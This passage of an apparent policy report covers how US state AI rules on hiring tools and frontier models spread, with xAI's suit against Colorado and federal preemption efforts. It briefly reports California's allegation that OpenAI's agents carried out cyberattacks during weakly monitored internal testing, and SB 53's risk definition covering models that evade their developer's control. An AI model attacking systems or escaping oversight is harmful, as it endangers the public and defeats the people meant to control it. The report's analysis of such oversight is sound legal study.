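| Denver | SB 26-189 | No, unless the ranking had no real effect on the result | Notice, explanation after rejection, correction, human review on request |
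| Los Angeles | Civil rights regulations | No | No unlawful discrimination; records for four years |
| Los Angeles | ADMT regulations | Yes, if the review meets all three conditions | Detailed notice, access, risk assessment, and an opt-out or an exception to it |

In New York City, the company needs an audit if the recruiter gives the software's ranking more weight than either experience or a writing test, even if she can overrule the ranking every time. If she weighs all three equally, the company probably doesn't need one.

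The company could avoid the yearly audit by attaching the job to its Denver office instead. Colorado's law would then arguably cover applicants in all four cities, because they would be seeking an opportunity in Colorado. If so, the company would have to give explanations to thousands of rejected applicants.

Illinois has no similar exemption for human review, so its ban on discriminatory effects applies however carefully the recruiter reads. It is less clear whether the company must notify applicants, because the statute refers to notifying employees and the state hasn't finished its rules. A cautious company would notify applicants too, since the law covers AI used in hiring. The separate video law doesn't apply because nobody recorded an interview.

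In Denver, the recruiter's diligence could at first count against the company. Under Colorado's October draft rules, reviewing a ranking that matches the result helps trigger the presumption of influence. To rebut it, the company would need records of what she read, and a general policy that "humans decide" probably wouldn't be enough.

The Los Angeles result depends on what the recruiter does when she reviews the ranking. At three minutes per file, she would need 250 hours to review all 5,000 applicants, or more than six working weeks for one job opening. If she looks over the ranked list and opens only the top 100 files, the software has probably rejected the other 4,900 without the human involvement California requires. The company would then owe the ADMT duties to the Californians among them.

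If 600 of the applicants live in California, she could read only their files in full, which would take 30 hours. That would be strange and perhaps unfair to the other applicants, but it would satisfy California's condition in about an eighth of the time. The company might also decide that giving the notice is cheaper than either option, particularly if it qualifies for the hiring exception to the opt-out.

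### What a single program would contain

These laws don't appear to contradict one another, so the company could meet the strictest version of each duty for every applicant in the country. It would still have to combine requirements from several laws, because even California and Colorado each require things the other doesn't.

| Part of the program | Main source | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits | Illinois and California discrimination rules | National |
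| Yearly independent audit with published ratios | New York City | Mostly local |
| Records for four years | California civil rights regulations | National |
| Detailed notice before the application | California ADMT rules | Either |
| Explanation within 30 days of a rejection | Colorado | Local |
| Access to the score | California ADMT rules | Local |
| Correction and human review on request | Colorado | Local |

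The company can easily extend its tests and records to other states because it has one model and probably one applicant database. The tests would have to cover age and disability, which New York City's audit leaves out.

The company could use one notice for everyone or vary it by state. For a single notice, it could put California's detailed version on the application form and post it on the careers page at least ten business days before using the tool, as New York City requires. But it would need to update the text for Illinois when the state settles its rules, and for Connecticut in October 2027. Connecticut's duties extend to employers that accept applications from its residents, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, so one applicant from Stamford could add Connecticut to the example as a fifth place. The company would also have to avoid promising people in Ohio rights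 it didn't intend to give them.

Appeals are the part that employers are most likely to offer only where the law requires it. In the earlier cost example, an employer spent $2,000 a year on human review because 1% of 5,000 applicants requested it, at $40 each. If Colorado's law covers 300 of those applicants, offering review only to them reduces the cost to $120 at the same request rate. The employer already has applicants' addresses, so it can identify those 300 at almost no cost.

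### Do different rules push firms toward the strictest one?

The case for following the strictest standard everywhere is fairly good for testing. New York City requires testing, Connecticut and California let employers use it in their defense, and the Illinois and Colorado discrimination laws make it risky for employers not to know what a tool does. A company that tests its model once therefore gets some benefit in all five jurisdictions. That benefit doesn't depend on any state copying another's audit, and federal discrimination law gives companies another reason to test.

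For the other duties, firms have more to gain from segmenting by jurisdiction or from staying outside the definitions. Some New York employers dropped their audits once the city clarified how much weight a score needed for the law to apply, and one employer stopped using its tools for city jobs. California's final ADMT definition also lets employers avoid coverage, and more may do so there because the rules describe exactly what the recruiter has to do for a tool to fall outside the definition. Differences between the laws also help firms that want weaker ones. Business groups have already cited California's narrower test when asking Colorado to narrow its own.

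Changes made to keep a product outside a legal definition can still spread nationally. A vendor could add a screen that requires recruiters to open each file, consider other evidence and record their reasons before rejecting anyone. That record would help a customer show human involvement in California, rebut the presumption in Colorado's draft rules and defend the weight it gave a score in New York City. The vendor could build the screen once and offer it to customers in other states.

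Such a screen would help applicants if recruiters used it to reconsider the ranking, but not much if they clicked through it in ten seconds. The vendor's logs could show which happens, but none of these laws requires a vendor to publish them.

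## Can Congress, the White House or the courts stop a state rule from spreading?

A company that builds one hiring program for several states needs to know whether those states' rules will last. Congress could displace them with a statute, but the Senate rejected one attempt and no later proposal has become law. President Trump's executive order on state AI laws can't displace them by itself. Courts can strike down individual laws, although in 2023 the Supreme Court made that harder when the complaint is mainly about the costs a law creates in other states. The clearest effect on a hiring rule so far comes from a lawsuit in Colorado, where the parties agreed to a pause that may prevent the state from enforcing its new law for months after it takes effect.

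### What a statute can do and an executive order can't

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can list what states may not regulate, or a court can find a conflict because a company can't obey both laws at once.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or direct agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, which sometimes include making regulations that override state law. But an order that doesn't rely on such a power does not change state law. A Manhattan bank that skipped its bias audit could not use such an order as a defense.

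### The federal attempts since 2025

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the budget bill. It covered automated decision systems by name and applied to cities as well as states, so it would have suspended New York City's audit rule along with Colorado's act. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) recounts.

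Trump then turned to the executive branch. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, he criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states with laws he opposed. He also called for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, which Attorney General Pam Bondi set up on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department was due to finish a review of state laws by March 11, but it still hadn't published its list of the most onerous ones in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

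The GW center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. That seems to overstate the order's effect, at least for Texas, whose governor signed its narrower AI law six months before the order. LexBlog attributes the changes in Colorado mostly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the order and xAI's suit affected the speed of the final rewrite.

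The White House followed in March 2026 with a National AI Legislative Framework. It is a proposal to Congress, so it changes no state law unless Congress acts on it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more detailed proposal on June 4 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Most hiring rules would probably survive, because a duty to notify applicants or commission an audit concerns how an employer uses a tool. Colorado's duties on vendors are less secure, because a company could argue that a law requiring it to document its training data targets development.

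In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were discussing a requirement that developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text. It could displace state hiring rules if its preemption clause covered more than catastrophic risk.

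| Attempt | Status in December 2026 | Effect on hiring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Senate removed it from the bill | Would have suspended them |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In force | None directly; encourages lawsuits and funding threats |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Proposal to Congress | None unless Congress enacts it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Not enacted | Probably spares duties on employers; vendor duties less certain |
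| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Not enacted | Depends on the preemption clause |

States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It asked a federal court to block the 2024 act, which was then due to start in less than three months. The company is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no offices in Colorado, but it has customers there. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the act covered Grok because customers can use it for decisions such as hiring. Human resources staff can ask it to screen résumés,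 for example. Each violation could have cost the company $20,000.

xAI made six constitutional claims. Two concerned free speech. The company argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, and that the disclosure duties would make it speak on a contested subject. Two more concerned interstate commerce: xAI said Colorado was regulating transactions in other states, and that the burden on national commerce far outweighed any local benefit. The company also called the act too vague to follow. Its last claim was that the act denied people equal protection, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

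The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint relied on equal protection and, as Jenner & Block noted, didn't raise the interstate claims. That may be partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, and the judge allowed the department to join on that basis.

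The Justice Department (2026) objected to both the diversity exemption and the requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. It argued that a company that must look for and correct disparities will end up adjusting its software by race and sex. That argument could threaten other hiring rules, such as Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects, which puts similar pressure on employers. New York City's law is less exposed because it sets no minimum impact ratio. The argument would also cast doubt on the disparate impact rules in federal employment law, so a court would have to consider it carefully before accepting all of it.

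### The pause in enforcement

On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement to pause the case. xAI will ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues, within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or start an enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, so the pause carried over to SB 26-189, which passed about two weeks later.

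If Colorado adopted its rules on December 31, 2026, xAI would have until January 28 to file. If the court then took three months to decide, the protected period would end around May 12. The law would be in effect during those months, but under the order's wording, the state couldn't enforce it then or later punish an employer for failing to give notice in February.

Lawyers disagree about who gets this protection. Jenner & Block describes the attorney general as agreeing not to enforce the act against xAI, while the National Law Review reads the order as preventing enforcement of the law generally. The order's text supports the second reading, since it bars enforcement without naming a protected company. But an employer would take a risk by relying on an agreement from a case it wasn't part of. The US Chamber of Commerce evidently didn't think the matter was settled, since Crenshaw was still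 asking Colorado for more time in October.

Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed Weiser as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will inherit the case, and because the suit is against the office, the order should bind her too. Once the order ends, she can set her own enforcement priorities.

By mid-November xAI had filed neither its injunction request nor an amended complaint. It will probably need to amend, because the replacement law removed much of what xAI had challenged, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the definition that contained the diversity exemption. That leaves little of the equal protection claim or of the claim that Colorado would force Grok to give different answers. xAI could still object to the documentation duties, undefined phrases such as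 "commercially reasonable", and the law's coverage of Colorado residents who apply for jobs elsewhere.

xAI may also have to show again that the law applies to it. Under the new law, a company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or intended the component for use in a covered tool, among other tests listed by Lowenstein Sandler. A general-purpose chatbot might fall outside that definition. xAI's own account of Grok as a résumé screener would help it stay in court, though it would also help Colorado enforce the law against the company later.

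### Pigs, software and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject. They almost always strike down a state law that favors local companies over outsiders. Colorado's hiring law gives a vendor in Denver the same duties as one in Utah, so it doesn't favor local companies.

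xAI's complaint was that the law would affect business elsewhere. To comply with the 2024 act, it said, it would have to "alter its products nationwide". That sounds like a California effect, and xAI presented it as a reason to strike the law down.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of very tightly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Producers argued that the law would force farms across the country to change because a single pig's meat goes to many buyers, and a farmer can't know in advance which cuts will end up in California.

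All nine justices agreed that a state law isn't invalid just because it affects how companies behave in other states, as many ordinary state laws do. The pork producers could give all their pigs more space, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. A software vendor facing a state hiring rule could likewise follow it in every state, offer a separate version for that state or stop selling there.

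The producers also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats local and outside companies alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this point five to four, and the majority didn't agree on why. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against money. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test, so it survives, but a company has to prove more than that compliance is expensive.

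xAI argued that the benefits of Colorado's act were speculative because the legislature had made no findings about AI discrimination, and that existing laws already banned discrimination. Those are reasonable criticisms of the act, but they don't establish a substantial burden on interstate commerce. If a vendor can limit a notice to Colorado applicants with a software setting, the burden elsewhere is close to zero. The claim would be stronger against a rule that forced a company to retrain a shared model, which xAI said the 2024 act might do. Even then, a court could find that the company had chosen to sell one model everywhere.

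A better argument for xAI is that Colorado directly regulates some transactions in other states. In *Ross* the Court left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. xAI gave the example of a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok for a medical decision. It also cited a 2022 appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law on bullion dealers that applied to sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

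The hiring equivalent is a Denver resident who is rejected for a job in Chicago. An employer with no business in Colorado would have a good argument against having to explain the rejection under Colorado law, but the law covers only companies that do business in the state, which gives them a connection to Colorado. A court could also exempt jobs outside Colorado and leave the rest of the law in force. New York City's audit requirement is much safer from this kind of challenge because it applies to jobs tied to offices in the city.

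These limits apply only when Congress has not legislated on the issue. Congress can preempt a state rule that the courts would uphold. It can also authorize one that they might strike down, as it did with California's car standards.

### Is a bias audit compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When a law requires a particular message, courts often apply "strict scrutiny", a test that states usually fail. The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly drawn.

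Courts apply an easier test to some commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in a lawyer's advertising. xAI argued that this exception covers only misleading advertisements. But two of the rulings it cited as examples of factual disclosures upheld calorie counts in New York restaurants and country-of-origin labels on meat, and neither requirement was mainly aimed at deceptive advertising. Some courts therefore read the exception more broadly than xAI does.

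A notice that an employer uses software to rank applicants gives a plain fact about the employer's own conduct, so it should be among the easiest disclosures to defend. A vendor's account of how it reduced the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" is harder to defend as a requirement, because the vendor must accept the state's idea of discrimination and judge its own product by it. xAI pointed out that researchers disagree about how to measure bias and what causes it. The Ninth Circuit accepted a related argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech.

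New York City's audit falls between the two. The city prescribes the formula, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 is reporting a calculation and doesn't have to call its tool biased. An employer could object that readers will take the number as an admission, and that even some auditors thought the formula was wrong. The city could avoid part of the problem by requiring the test but not its publication, since running a test is conduct more than speech, but that would remove the public record that outsiders use to study the law.

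xAI proposed that Colorado test AI models itself and publish the results. This could work for a public chatbot, but not for most hiring tools. To find out how a hospital's ranking system treats older nurses, the state would need the hospital's settings and its applicants' records. The company also argued that AI developers already publish studies of bias in their models. Those studies have the same weakness, because a general test of a language model can't show what happens after an employer adds its own instructions and cutoff.

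No court has ruled on these arguments in the Colorado case. xAI lost an early ruling in another speech case in September 2026, when a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so little can be inferred from the decision about whether a state can require a bias audit. xAI has appealed.

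### Should one state's voters decide for everyone?

If California's rules determine which hiring software Ohio employers can buy, Ohio employers and applicants live under a policy set by legislators they can't vote for. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* makes this objection and names the California effect as the cause. It quotes Trump's warning that without a federal standard, "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules".

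The institute adds that small companies suffer most. It cites an estimate that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, more than a tenth of a typical startup's monthly budget of roughly $55,000. The bills it warned about included AB 1018, a California proposal on automated decisions that later died.

Defenders of state rules reply that a state is entitled to protect its own residents and to set conditions for doing business there. New York City doesn't forbid anyone to sell an unaudited tool in Ohio. If a vendor sells one version everywhere because that is cheaper, that is the vendor's choice, and Ohio can still pass its own law. Congress, which represents voters in every state, can also step in if enough of its members agree. A moratorium with no federal standard would have kept New Yorkers from having a rule without giving Ohioans one.

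This reply is convincing only to the extent that vendors have a free choice. If a company can turn on a notice for one city alone, that city's voters have decided very little for anyone else. If a rule required an expensive new model, and no vendor could afford to maintain two, it would be fair to say that one state had decided for the country. The evidence on hiring rules mostly fits the first case. Employers can easily keep notices local, and one company kept its tools out of New York City. The democratic objection is reasonable in principle, but these laws have rarely caused that problem so far.

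It is also unclear whether the people affected would object. An Ohio applicant might be glad that a vendor had tested its model for New York, though an Ohio vendor with thin margins might object.

### Building for a law that may not last

The threat of preemption makes companies less likely to build a state's rule into a national product, even if Congress never acts. Suppose a vendor can either redesign its product for everyone at a one-time cost of $600,000, or build an add-on for customers in the regulated state for $200,000 plus $200,000 a year in maintenance. (These numbers are invented.) Over three years the add-on costs $800,000, so the vendor should choose the redesign if it expects the law to last that long.

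Now suppose there is a probability p that Congress displaces the law after one year. The vendor could then drop the add-on after spending only $400,000, but it would already have spent the full $600,000 on a redesign. The expected cost of the add-on is

$800,000 − $400,000·p

which is below $600,000 whenever p is more than 50%. A lower chance would be enough if the redesign were more expensive or also made the product less attractive to customers in other states.

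Temporary preemption would give vendors more reason to choose the add-on. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block certain state laws for three years, after which they could presumably return. A vendor facing a law that might disappear in 2027 and return in 2030 would want a feature it could turn off and back on. Colorado's pause has a similar effect, because a vendor that expects no enforcement before May has less reason to rush a redesign in January.

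Preemption is less of a threat to bias testing, because a statute about AI development wouldn't end federal discrimination suits. Colorado's pause doesn't cover California's duties on automated decision-making technology, so a vendor with customers in both states still has a reason to finish the features that both laws require. It can postpone the features that only Colorado requires until the court rules.

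## What does this suggest for the regulation of frontier models?

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws regulating the developers of frontier models, which are among the largest and most advanced general-purpose AI models. These laws will probably affect more of the country than any hiring rule has, because a developer usually has one safety policy and a few main models for all its users. But the laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and several developers were publishing much of it before any state required it. There is little evidence so far that the laws have changed the models.

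### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly 300 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

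A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

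Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. About every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, much as New York City sets no minimum impact ratio. A developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards in a framework that it must then follow. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

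The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and with Illinois's SB 315, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
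| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

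A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

### How closely the states copied one another

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had a second threshold, a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators replaced much of the text with California's.

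The final act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It also repeats California's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry practice. The act drops the ban on unsafe releases. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, but copying California weakened the law on the main question of what a developer may release.

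Illinois copied the same template and made it stricter by adding the audit. California's legislature had removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In hiring, by contrast, no state appears to have copied New York City's mandatory audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also treats Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for employees as an advance on California's SB 53. But SB 53 already requires large developers to have such a channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to directors.

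This is de jure spread, and it happened much faster than in hiring. One likely reason is that legislators copied duties that the leading developers already partly met, so the industry had less to oppose. By contrast, Colorado's 2024 act would have required impact assessments from employers that had never done one.

The copied rules are also easier to satisfy together than hiring rules are. They are largely what Frankenreiter calls "nested," meaning that complying with the strictest rule satisfies the others. For example, a developer that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

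Companies still have to meet some duties state by state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard". These descriptions fit the filings, since New York and Illinois each require an ownership statement, a list of contacts and a share of the agency's costs. But those are small administrative tasks for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit is the only large duty that one state imposes alone.

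### How frontier models differ from hiring tools

| | Hiring tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Mostly employers | The developer |
| How many firms | Thousands of employers and more than 250 tools | Few enough for New York and Illinois to publish a list |
| What a duty attaches to | A job, an applicant or one employer's use of a tool | A developer, and each model it releases |
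| How a firm can avoid the duty | Give the score less weight, move the job or switch off the tool | Train below the threshold, or keep its models out of the state |
| Who enforces | City and state agencies, with private suits under some laws | Mainly state attorneys general |

Outsiders can't tell how many employers need an audit in New York City. A developer's revenue and computing power are easier to establish. New York and Illinois must also each publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so people will notice if a well-known developer is missing.

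Unlike most hiring rules, frontier laws also place the duty on the company that can change the model. A frontier developer has the model, the test results and the staff who trained it, so it can't blame a supplier for a missing risk assessment.

It would also be harder for a developer to leave a state than for an employer to switch off a hiring tool there. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York State. To avoid the Act, a developer would have to turn away the state's banks, law firms and media companies, and do no work on its frontier models there. Leaving California would be harder still for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which are all headquartered there.

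New York has also made firmer plans to pay for enforcement than Colorado did for its hiring law. It will charge large developers for the full cost of the office that administers the RAISE Act, so the office will depend less on the state budget. The office will also have only a few companies to watch, whereas New York City's consumer agency has to watch every employer in the city that might be using a covered tool. These advantages don't guarantee strict enforcement.

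### Why one framework is hard to divide

An employer can limit a notice to city residents, but a developer can't limit a safety framework to Californians, because anyone can read it on the developer's website. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover the developer's frontier models, whoever uses them. If the framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before release, the developer has to run that test once, and the result is the same for users in every state.

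SB 53 applies to the developer's conduct as a whole, so a California company that publishes one framework for all its models is obeying the law. Users in Ohio therefore benefit from SB 53 without any de facto spread. The claims against Workday under California law work similarly. A developer with no business in California that adopted SB 53's ten topics would be a much better example of a California effect.

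The earlier cost model explains why a change to training would also tend to apply everywhere. Suppose a state required a safer training method that made the model slightly less popular, costing the developer $1 a year for each of its 100 million users outside the state. (All numbers are invented.) Using the safer model everywhere would cost $100 million a year. If training and maintaining a second model cost $300 million a year, the developer would use the safer one for everybody.

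Suppose the state instead required the developer to switch off one feature, with the same loss of $1 per user. A setting that controls the feature by location might cost $2 million a year. The developer would switch the feature off only in that state and keep the $100 million.

Features, release dates and access are therefore the easiest things for developers to vary by place. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected, and Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than in the United States. A developer could do the same by state. Sports-betting apps already check which state a customer is in before accepting a bet. Location checks are imperfect because people travel and can disguise their location, but a reasonable effort may satisfy a regulator.

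The current laws give developers little reason to divide the market by state. If a developer delayed a model in New York because its transparency report wasn't ready, it would still need much the same report for California. A law that banned a popular feature would give developers a stronger reason, but none of the three laws does that.

Developers can also treat their public products and their internal experiments differently. In its complaint against OpenAI, discussed below, California alleges that the company puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out, or removes them, while it experiments. A safeguard could be standard in every product sold in the country and still be missing inside the company, where the most capable models are running. SB 53 covers internal use in both the framework and the confidential summaries, but it lets the developer decide what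 protection is enough.

### Josephson's forecast

In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written during a University of Chicago research fellowship on existential risk, Josephson tried to predict which AI rules would spread from California, using Bradford's five conditions. He put the chance of a de facto California effect at about 80% for both rules on training data and risk-based rules like those in the EU's AI Act, but only 20% for rules based on computing power.

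His training-data rule would have required safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. A developer can't reliably find and remove that information from billions of web pages, and couldn't avoid the rule by moving to Nevada. A rule about training data would also force the early, expensive split that Siegmann and Anderljung described. His argument is weaker where it relies on earlier privacy laws having spread. He acknowledged finding no formal analysis of whether California's laws had spread, and Frankenreiter found that most American sites that met the EU's privacy rules for Europeans didn't do so for Americans.

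Josephson imagined a computing-power rule that would require certain safety features in any model trained with more than a set number of operations. He had two main doubts. The public didn't seem to want such a rule, and he found no serious discussion of one after about an hour of searching. He also thought developers could cheaply split their product into separate versions late in development. They regularly save copies during training, so a company might sell Californians a copy saved before the model crossed the threshold and the finished model elsewhere. It could blame safety or the law for the weaker performance.

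The first doubt no longer applies, since three states now use a computing threshold. His second doubt applies less to SB 53 than to the rule he had in mind, because SB 53 treats anyone who has trained a model above the threshold as a frontier developer. A company that sold only the early copy in California would still need a framework covering the finished model. Selling only the early copy might work better in New York, because the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models with some presence in the state. The developer would have to keep the finished model out of New York altogether, including its own offices there.

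The threshold still has another weakness that Josephson saw. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss some of them. Josephson recommended that a panel of experts revise the threshold. California's milder version requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

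His 20% estimate was for a rule requiring safety features, which would make a company choose between two products. SB 53 uses computing power only to decide who must publish and report. A developer gains almost nothing by dividing those duties, so the spread of frameworks wouldn't prove him wrong about safety features.

### What developers published before and after SB 53

The leading developers had frameworks well before California required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. The California legislature acknowledged this history in SB 53's findings but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

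A framework on a developer's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of SB 53's influence. The EU is another possible cause. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, it also asks developers to write a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code before SB 53 became law.

Anthropic has given the clearest sign that SB 53 changed something. In December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect, it published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" and said it would use the document to comply with SB 53. Given the timing and the stated reason, the law very probably caused the document. But Anthropic also said that much of the content reflected practices it had followed for years, and it kept its older policy as a voluntary one. Its account gives no reason to think SB 53 changed how the company trains or tests its models.

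Having two documents also lets a developer separate its obligations from its goals. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious developer might put only its safest promises there and leave the more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk. The law could then make developers keep modest promises more reliably without leading them to commit to more.

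Incident reports might eventually provide better evidence, but nobody outside the government can count them yet. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law. Its first summary, with anonymous and combined figures, is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's and Illinois's summaries follow in 2028 and 2029. A low number in California's first summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers had few incidents, missed some, or decided that what happened didn't meet the definition.

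In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI urged California to harmonize its rules with federal and international ones. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI got only a small part of this. SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the standard is at least as strict. The law doesn't mention the EU's code. New York copied the provision but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of more of its law, but only if the standard also requires independent audits.

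The letter only partly fits Vogel's account. OpenAI wanted California to accept work it was already doing for others, but it was trying to avoid an extra rule, while Vogel's exporters wanted their rivals at home to face the same costs. Anthropic was closer to Vogel's exporters, because it endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed and already published most of what the bill required.

Other developers have gone to court. At the end of December 2025, xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what they removed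 and why.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California itself has since sued a frontier developer. The case resembles the one against Workday more than an ordinary enforcement action under a new AI law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a suit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

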